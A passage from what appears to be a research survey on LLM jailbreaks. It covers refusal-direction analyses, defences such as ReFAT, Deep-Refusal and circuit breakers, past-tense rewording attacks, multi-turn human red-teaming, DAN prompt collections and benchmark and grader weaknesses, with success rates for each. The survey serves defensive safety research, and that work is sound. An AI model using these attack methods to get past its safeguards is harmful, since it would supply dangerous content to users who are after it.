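In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks on three models. For the prompts that succeeded, they measured how each attack moved the activations compared with the plain request. All four attacks moved them away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

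The team then reset the activation along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests while the models answered the jailbreaks. Almost all the jailbreaks then failed. Scores for knowledge and conversation hardly changed, so the reset had not made the models refuse everything. Resetting the activation would have made little difference to an attack that didn't lower it, so lowering it seems to be a necessary step in all four attacks.

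But attacks may reach that step in different ways. One customer of the bookshop might get a spoiler by hiding that a question is about the ending, and another by persuading the assistant that spoilers are allowed. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

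Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested more types of jailbreak, several of which specify the form of the answer, such as a poem, structured data or a Wikipedia article. For each type, they averaged the difference in activations between the jailbreak and the plain version of the same request. They then subtracted each of these "jailbreak vectors" from the activations while the model answered jailbreaks of 12 to 14 types. All of these jailbreaks had succeeded before, so the success rate without subtraction was 100%. The table gives the rate after subtracting each vector.

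| Source of the vector | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Poems | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Examples as structured data | 3% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Wikipedia article | 13% | 10% | under 1% | 6% |
| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

A correction derived from poems stopped nearly all the other jailbreaks, including ones that lead to very different forms of answer. This is evidence against the idea that each kind of harmful answer needs its own defence. However, the correction pushes activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. A vector that also made the model refuse harmless requests would do just as well in this test. The experiment also edits the model while it is running, so it doesn't show what the model would learn from training on poems.

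Ball and colleagues also examined whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Most successful types of jailbreak reduced the activation along a harmfulness direction, but the size of the reduction did not predict the success rate. A persona called "evil confidant" reduced it relatively little on Qwen1.5-14B and still succeeded on 97% of requests. The team concluded that jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

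In the study that compared several defences with targeted LAT, Assogba and colleagues also found that a correction based on some attacks could protect against others. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that changed most consistently when five wrapper attacks surrounded a harmful request. Shifting those features back also protected against six re-writer attacks and a wrapper left out of the selection. But effective protection often required tens to hundreds of features, so what the attacks have in common may be too complex for one direction to capture. Models also tended to follow ordinary instructions less well as they became safer. Part of what jailbreaks share may therefore be a stronger push to follow instructions, which a defence can't remove without also making the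 model worse at following ordinary ones.

### Evidence for several mechanisms

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions instead of averaging activations. They looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Starting from perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, they defined a "concept cone" as all the combinations

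$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

leaving out the case where every λ is zero. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because removing one at an early layer can weaken the other at a later layer. The team therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, where removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged throughout the model, and found several. On Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions at once made the model comply more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard refusal direction. If all the directions belonged to one mechanism, removing extra ones should have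 added little.

Prompts can affect these directions too. The team optimised GCG suffixes to suppress one of them, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that such prompts exist, but ordinary jailbreaks may not work this way, since the search was designed to suppress that direction.

The experiment also has the restriction that Chen and colleagues criticise in adversarial training. The team searched for each direction by making a fixed harmful answer more likely, using the first 30 tokens the model wrote when they removed the standard refusal direction. The results therefore show several internal routes to the same answers, but not whether other kinds of answer have separate routes. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have hidden distinct mechanisms, and suggest varying the targets or rewarding any answer that a judge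 considers harmful.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether signs of success in one attack are also present in another. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on all five models, and over 80% on three, when tested on attack methods from their training data. The team then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety tuning, where the probes transferred more reliably.

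Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. But a probe can predict success on familiar attacks by detecting which method a prompt uses, because some methods work much more often than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. Recognising known methods doesn't help with a new one, even if it suppresses refusal in the same way. Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to edit activations, which made models more or less likely to comply. The features therefore affect behaviour, but this doesn't show that each attack depends on different ones.

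### The same similarity read in two ways

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated refusal directions for 11 types of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which the team took as evidence that the directions are distinct. Ball and colleagues had found a similar range for their jailbreak vectors but took it as evidence of a shared mechanism.

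The two readings are compatible. Suppose that each direction, with length 1, consists of a shared part s and a part of its own, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another:

$$v_i = s + u_i, \qquad v_i\cdot v_j = \lVert s\rVert^2 \quad (i\neq j)$$

A similarity of 0.5 then means that the shared part makes up half of each direction's squared length. Removing the shared part from a direction eliminates that half, while removing another direction from it eliminates only a quarter (0.5² = 0.25). The average of many directions is close to the shared part because the individual parts partly cancel out.

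This may explain the results of the removal experiments by Joad and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing. The first row is the median over the 11 separate directions, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
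| One direction from a mixture of all types | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction worked far better than most of the separate ones. The exact figures for the separate directions are less certain, because the paper also reports that removing its main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.8% for that direction on Gemma. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse at similar rates, but the wording of the refusals differed. Refusal therefore appears to have a common core and more specialised parts. The experiment covered only types of refused request, so it does not show whether different kinds of harmful answer also share a core.

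*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared the most likely openings of newer models' answers with and without nine attacks. It sorted the high-risk openings into three groups: those already high-risk for the plain request, those among the 100 most likely openings for the plain request but high-risk only under attack, and those from outside that 100.

On Gemma 4, 75.6% of the high-risk openings belonged to the last group. On Qwen 3.8, 56.7% belonged to the middle group, so the same attacks can have different effects on different models. The paper uses these groups to describe what happens and does not claim that they are separate causes. The Gemma figure matters for adversarial training because developers who chose target completions from the openings that were already likely on Gemma 4 would miss most of those the attacks produced. However, a new opening can lead to a familiar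 kind of answer.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu and colleagues used their finding to build a defence called ReFAT. During training, the method removes the refusal direction from about half of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the model. ReFAT doesn't search for a perturbation, so a training step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for training on embedding attacks.

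The team justifies this shortcut partly by showing that the refusal direction reduces safety nearly as much as the worst perturbation they tested, but they tested only 99 random ones. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually weak attacks, and a gradient search might find much stronger ones.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three judges. "Direct removal" means deleting the refusal direction from the activations during the test.

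| Attack | Llama-3-8B, original | Embedding attacks | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Mistral-7B, original | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% | 63.5% | 16.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% | 69.7% | 21.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.4% | 28.5% |
| Human-written | 7.1% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.5% | 72.9% | 6.5% |
| Direct removal | 53.3% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 21.1% |

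Training against one internal change clearly improved resistance to several different kinds of attack. Over-refusal does not explain this on Llama, which answered about 97% of harmless XSTest requests both before and after training. However, ReFAT far outperformed the other defences only against direct removal, the attack used in its training. Targeted LAT resisted GCG better than ReFAT did, even though direct removal still succeeded against it 45.0% of the time. A model can therefore become harder to jailbreak through prompts while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction, perhaps because it has learned to keep that direction active.

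More than a quarter of AutoDAN's attacks still worked on the Mistral model after ReFAT. Even if every attack on the original model suppresses the refusal direction, training against that direction may not stop every attack. A model that learns to refuse without the direction has to rely on some other internal signal, which a new attack may suppress. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the measurements on the trained model, using the attacks that still succeed.

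Yu and colleagues published two of the remaining failures on Llama-3-8B. In one, a GCG string that included the word "italiano" made the model give harmful code with an explanation in Italian. In the other, the model explained in slang how to exploit a server. The team suspects that the model was less likely to refuse because the instructions used to calculate the refusal direction were in a different style of language. They recommend using more varied instructions, and Joad and colleagues' result with the mixed direction supports that advice.

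These failures are the kind of blind spot that Chen and colleagues predict, although two examples can't show how common it is. Samples from the original Llama also fit their claim that removing the refusal direction tends to produce direct compliance. With the direction removed, the model answered a request about identity theft with a cheerful remark followed by numbered steps. But the form of the answer also depends on the request, since Arditi and colleagues got an article when they removed the direction and asked for a defamatory one. More varied requests might therefore broaden ReFAT's behavioural coverage without changing its single perturbation.

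Deep-Refusal, a related defence from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction at random places in the model. For layer l and token t, the activation becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\;\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

where Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Any particular activation therefore loses the direction with probability p². The model has to refuse when the direction is missing from some layers and tokens but present in others. For some training examples, the method also places the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through.

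Xie and colleagues report that Deep-Refusal reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. They tested it against prefilling and removal of the refusal direction, which closely resemble the attacks used in training, so part of the reduction reflects the model's familiarity with them. Unlike ReFAT, Deep-Refusal calculates the refusal direction once, before training, because the team found that updating it gave unstable results. If training changes how the model refuses, removing the old direction may become a weaker attack.

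In Chen and colleagues' comparison, both defences remained about as vulnerable to the code disguise as targeted LAT. One possible reason is that removing the refusal direction simulates a model that fails to refuse but may still have other signs that a request is harmful. If an encrypted request hides those signs, this training gives the model little practice in finding them.

### Circuit breakers

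Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence that targets harmful content instead of refusal. According to Assogba and colleagues, the training makes the model's representation of harmful content perpendicular to the original model's. The defence is meant to work whatever prompt produced the content, so developers don't need to simulate an attack.

This approach depends on harmful outputs having more similar representations inside the model than attack prompts do. If the model represents instructions for a crime similarly in prose, code and Italian, disrupting them in one form should disrupt them in the others. Otherwise, the harmful training texts need to cover those forms. Yu and colleagues, who reused the circuit-breaker data, say that an uncensored language model wrote the harmful answers in it. The range of behaviour the data covers therefore depends on how that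 model tends to answer.

Stronger attacks have exposed gaps in circuit breakers, as Geisler and colleagues showed with GCG. Xie and colleagues also bypassed circuit breakers by prefilling and by removing the refusal direction. They add that the defence often makes the model produce gibberish when it should clearly refuse.

Assogba and colleagues found that the fluency of answers to harmful requests fell close to zero for three of the four models they trained with circuit breakers. The method is supposed to disrupt those answers, so the low scores don't show that ordinary answers suffered. The successful attacks are more serious evidence against the defence, because they show that some harmful content escapes disruption. They don't show whether it escapes because it takes an unfamiliar form, but researchers could check by comparing the form of the answers that get through with the texts used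 in training.

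## Real jailbreaks, human testers and deployed systems

Attackers outside the laboratory choose their own methods, so their successes could show whether blind spots matter in practice. But most people who collect real jailbreaks record only the prompts and whether each one worked, not what the model wrote.

### Collections and contests

DAN templates, which still got past AdvGRPO's best defender about a quarter of the time, began as prompts that ChatGPT users shared online. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. It identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from labels given by the people who posted them. A program then found 131 groups of similarly worded jailbreaks, but only 11 contained nine or more prompts.

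This grouping describes prompt coverage, although the prompts in some of the larger groups also specify a form of answer. One group's prompts call for profanity in every sentence, another's for a narrative, and a third's for opposing replies from two characters. Real attackers therefore request different forms, but Shen and colleagues didn't record whether the responses took those forms, because they counted an attack as successful whenever the response answered the question.

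The team tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. The prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average against GPT-3.5, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. In November 2023, OpenAI released an updated ChatGPT, and 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time against it. But when the team changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The new protection seems to have depended on exact wording, which is a much narrower weakness than a missing kind of answer. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retrained the model or added a filter.

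Templates also make it hard to predict what a model will produce, because they leave the request open. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that JailbreakChat, one of the websites in the collection, published prompts that an attacker could combine with any harmful request. Visitors voted on whether each prompt worked. The same template might lead to a recipe, an email or a computer program, depending on the request.

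Contests provide fuller records of attacks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations. The researchers labelled each conversation with every technique it contained. Roles and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the conversations and succeeded 15.1% of the time. Encoding and other ways of obscuring the text succeeded 9.4% of the time, and plain requests succeeded 6.4% of the time.

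These rates partly depend on which tasks the students were attempting. There were nine tasks, including eliciting gender bias and extracting a secret word, and one had a success rate of 48%. Techniques that students used often on that task would seem more effective than they were. The tasks also describe the attacker's goal, not the form of the answer. The researchers kept the model's replies, so someone could still sort the 185 successes by form.

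Newer classifications also focus on the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides attacks into 17 mechanisms by how they get past a model's safety controls. Its first release covers all eight broader categories but not every mechanism. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) does distinguish between outcomes, in a public contest with 217 active players. Challenges that involved manipulating the model's output had a success rate of about 82.5%, compared with 74.6% for extracting protected data. Two categories are too few to show much about behavioural coverage.

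The largest contests target AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, and many of the attacks are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attackers in one such contest succeeded almost every time and that their attacks often worked on other models, which suggests that models share many weaknesses. But even a very large collection of attacks may contain little variety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest whose organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed word still counted as new.

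### Requests in the past tense

The clearest blind spot in real models involves simply putting a harmful request in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They made 20 attempts at each request and counted the jailbreak as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The table shows results for six of the eight models they tested, with GPT-4 as the judge.

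| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repetition explains some of these successes. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, they got a harmful answer to half of the requests, even with a strict grader. But a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, so repetition can't be the main cause. The judge also affects the measured success rate, which for GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88% with a judge based on Llama-3 70B.

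R2D2, a model trained against GCG, did worst of all. It was also the weakest model on direct requests, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training made it more vulnerable. But its resistance to GCG's token strings gave it little protection against direct requests.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the past tense works better than the future tense. Training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as less dangerous. Only the first is a gap in coverage. A model that treats historical questions as less dangerous than they are might still do so after being trained on many other kinds of attack.

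Changing the tense can also change the kind of answer. One of the paper's examples starts as a request for a social media post that encourages drunk driving, and becomes a question about how people encouraged it in the past. A natural answer describes such posts instead of supplying one. The attack worked well for general knowledge but sometimes worked less well for specific outputs, such as a poem praising a particular event. Past-tense prompts may therefore lead to explanations more often than to finished texts, but the researchers did not sort the answers into these two kinds.

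To see whether training could close the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the models on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
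| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

About eight rewordings of each of 50 requests were enough to protect the model on new requests. This supports the case for coverage, because adding the missing kind of example largely fixed the problem. It also suggests that refusal carries over well between topics within a single kind of rewording, since such a small set would have achieved little if every new request had needed its own examples.

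All four fine-tuned models were trained on the same 394 refusals, and only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from about 19,300 examples in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. However, attacks stopped working only when the model also refused many more harmless requests, so some of the protection probably came from a general tendency to refuse. Adding harmless questions about the past to the training data might have reduced these unnecessary refusals, as harmless prompts that resemble attacks did in WildJailbreak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests.

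They tested the repaired models only on direct and past-tense requests, so the experiment did not measure protection against other ways of rewording a request. Wu and colleagues later found that training on past-tense prompts gave no protection against personas. Refusal may therefore generalise easily within one kind of rewording but poorly to other kinds.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) tested past-tense and future-tense requests on image generators. Past-tense requests succeeded 41% of the time against GPT-Image-2 and 57% against Gemini Nano Banana Pro, at the largest number of attempts tested. Future-tense requests were again less effective, at 20% and 30%. Image generators have different filters from chatbots, so these rates may not apply to current text models.

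### Human testers against trained defences

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences that had performed well in the earlier experiments. Experienced testers chatted with each model over several turns, without access to its internals. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request. The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks.

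The table gives success rates on 240 HarmBench requests for three defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The DERTA method trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Targeted LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

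A developer who relied on the automated attacks would have badly overestimated the first two defences. The testers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a commercial model with circuit breakers. Its developers had reported that no automated attacks succeeded, although they may have given the model different instructions.

Li and colleagues warn that the gap does not reflect a fair contest between people and programs. The human testers had more turns, could adjust the randomness of the answers and cost far more. But the rules for counting a human success were stricter, because a human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to approve each jailbreak after the tester declared success. GPT-4o rejected about 11% of the jailbreaks against LAT that reviewers had accepted.

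The study also has no results from human testers for the original Llama-3-8B, so nobody can say how much LAT helped against these testers. One tester found the LAT model only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another found it harder than most models.

Multi-turn conversation accounts for much of the testers' advantage. Across the defences, 91.6% of successful conversations on HarmBench took more than one turn. If the same share applied to LAT, single-turn successes would cover about 6% of the requests, fewer than the automated attacks achieved combined. The testers had no reason to limit themselves to one message, so they could probably have exceeded 6% with single messages if they had tried.

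*Automating Deception* (2025) offers a closer comparison because it measured attacks with and without the conversation leading up to them. For requests about illegal activities, the success rate on GPT-4o mini rose from 0.7% to 33.5% with the earlier turns included, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed close to zero either way. For offensive content, the conversation made some models, including GPT-5 mini, less likely to comply. So leaving the conversation out of training data can matter much more for one model than for another.

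Long conversations widen the range of attack prompts, and there are hints that the answers varied too. One of the seven tactics in Li and colleagues' classification is asking for a particular style or format. Testers who described what worked against LAT mentioned changing the genre of a text, turning fiction into web-page code and asking for a certain tone. A reversal trick that often worked on CYGNET and DERTA almost never worked on LAT, so the defences did not all have the same weak points.

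These comments are the closest the study comes to evidence about kinds of answer. The published dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations and labels each conversation with its main tactic. Li and colleagues removed all model answers for safety reasons, so outside researchers can study how people attacked the models but not what they obtained.

Testing against a fixed list also misses attackers who adapt to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attackers can bypass existing defences.

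### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Current models from the leading developers are much harder to jailbreak than those in the earlier studies. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Neither a random search nor an expert-guided one found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but both found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

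Around the time of GPT-5's release, Davies, whose team tests safeguards with several frontier developers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model still had universal jailbreaks, though finding them took far more effort than before. The leaderboard found none, but that may be partly because of how long the search lasted. The leaderboard's cost figures for the two strongest models are lower limits on what an attacker would have to spend.

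Counts of less reliable jailbreaks show a similar improvement. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model partway through testing. A falling count of known jailbreaks could reflect either broad protection or familiarity with the ones already in circulation.

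Models' resistance to jailbreaks is still uneven. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models tested resisted most attacks, but each had an attack success rate above 10% in at least one part of the study. They differed mainly in how well they withstood persuasion. Newer versions were not always safer, as Fable 5 gave 620 harmful answers and the later Fable 5.1 gave 1,282. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315.

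Differences between models can be far larger than that. The next table uses figures from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) to show the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within its allowed number of attempts. DSN, like GCG, searches for a string of tokens, while the Adaptive attack tailors its prompt to the model.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
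| Adaptive | 2% | 100% | 9% | 44% |
| DSN | 97% | 30% | 13% | 2% |
| GCG | 42% | 40% | 15% | 2% |

A test with DSN alone would rank Llama 3 well above Llama 2, and a test with Adaptive alone would reverse the order. Claude Sonnet 4 looks almost invulnerable to two of the attacks and quite weak against the third. These results are consistent with blind spots, but all three rows describe prompts rather than answers.

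The form of the answer may matter more as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks impaired Claude models on five capability tests. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at length. A complicated disguise can make a small model's answer useless, which limits the harm even if the model fails to refuse. Stronger models offer much less of this accidental protection, so developers have more reason to cover unusual kinds of answer.

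Some alleged jailbreaks involve no disguise. In June 2026, the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls after reports of a jailbreak. According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), researchers had given the model code with known and planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems. Programmers make the same request to protect their own software. Training on more kinds of harmful answer would not settle such a case, because the difficulty is deciding whether the answer is harmful.

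### How developers widen their defences

Developers have tried to broaden their attacks by doing more than collecting extra prompts. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI drew some of their attack generator's goals from records of human attacks and rewarded the generator for varying its style and tactics. For attacks hidden in outside material, some goals specified the style of the model's reply, such as talking like a pirate or writing in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Few other researchers have planned so explicitly for variety in the form of the answer.

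A pirate accent isn't harmful in itself, though, and the goal in these cases was to make the model obey the wrong instructions. Beutel and colleagues recommend combining their generator with adversarial training, but their experiments compare attack generators, not models trained on the attacks, so they don't show whether a broader attack set protects a model better than a narrow one of the same size.

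Anthropic has put much of its effort into filters that work alongside the model. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A grading model compared each answer with the one a model without safeguards would give, so the amount of useful detail counted for more than the form of the answer. Anthropic reports that the filters defended against universal jailbreaks over thousands of hours of testing, but this result is for the whole system and doesn't show how well the model itself refuses.

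OpenAI took another approach in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to work out how they apply before it answers. In principle, the model could then recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise, because it would consider how the answer would be used. OpenAI claims that the protection carries over to jailbreaks absent from training. If so, developers could rely less on simulating every kind of attack.

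Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave this idea an early test by trying the past-tense attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, two reasoning models that OpenAI had trained to think about its usage policies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview. When it succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often showed that the model recognised the request might be harmful, but applied the policies too leniently and answered because the question was about history.

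The answers were often less useful than these rates suggest. When asked for a harmful article, for example, a model might only explain in general terms how people write one. The Llama-3 judge rated the attack successful on 50% of requests for both models. Reasoning about the rules may therefore have changed the kind of answer the attack obtained without making refusals much more common. Both models date from 2024, and later reasoning models may do better.

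Outsiders can't easily check how far the protection carries over. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculated that some of the main results for deliberative alignment would not be statistically conclusive on public datasets alone. OpenAI had larger internal datasets, which provide stronger evidence, but other researchers cannot repeat those tests. Beyer and colleagues credit OpenAI with being one of the few developers to report uncertainty.

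### Why deployed systems are hard to compare

Even perfect records of real jailbreaks would leave the cause of a failure unclear, because a deployed system is more than a trained model. If a filter screens the prompts first, the rate at which an attack succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes the filter}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{passes the filter})$$

The filters on the o1 models blocked an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones, so they let through 22% and 73% respectively. If the model then complied equally often with both kinds, past-tense attacks would still succeed more than three times as often because of the filters. More varied adversarial training of the model would not fix that gap in the filters.

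Models also differ in size, training data and release date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, ran 11 attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that newer models generally resisted them better. Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attacker's instructions. A small model that garbles its reply to a harmful request disguised as code looks safe without having learned to refuse. Its successor might fail the same test because it writes better code.

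Fixed benchmarks can also be narrow and repetitive. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, contains more than 20 about bombs, some of them nearly identical. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AdvBench requests about political campaigns had a cosine similarity of 0.98. The paper's own benchmark covers 76 types of crime, compared with five in AdvBench, and its requests on the same topic had a maximum similarity of 0.71. A model trained on a few common topics could do well on AdvBench and much worse on a wider set.

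Beyer and colleagues think such repetition contributes to blind spots as well as hiding them. Most test requests are short, direct and in English, and developers who train on similar data may never notice that a past-tense or translated version gets past the model's safety training. They also cite evidence that safety training in one language does not fully protect a model in others, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier work in which it usually did. Adding topics alone would not settle this disagreement, since a benchmark can cover every crime in one language and one style.

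Many benchmarks are also too small to detect modest differences. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, Beyer and colleagues calculate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. The same method shows how much the past-tense repair leaves uncertain. None of the 50 test requests worked in the 5% mixture, and the upper limit on the true rate is the value of p for which such a result would happen only 2.5% of the time:

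$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.07$$

About one in 14 new requests might therefore still have succeeded. These limits also assume that future requests resemble the ones in the test, and a real attacker would try to write requests that don't.

Technical choices in an evaluation can affect the measured success rate as much as the defence does. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable settings, all with a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Many differences between competing defences are smaller than this range. Comparing results from separate papers is especially risky because researchers often don't report these settings.

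The grader may also miss harmful answers in unusual forms. Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini had not openly refused, and people judged that 73 of them fully answered the harmful question. StrongREJECT detected only about a quarter of these successes, while a grader from another benchmark, JailbreakRadar, detected nearly all of them but also counted many failures as successes. Huang and colleagues think that jailbreaks cause errors by adding irrelevant material to answers, and that StrongREJECT's abstract criteria make it too cautious. Turning its graded score into a yes-or-no verdict may also have made it look worse. But if the grader misjudges harmful answers written as a play or a block of code, a model could appear to avoid exactly the kinds of answer that its training had missed.
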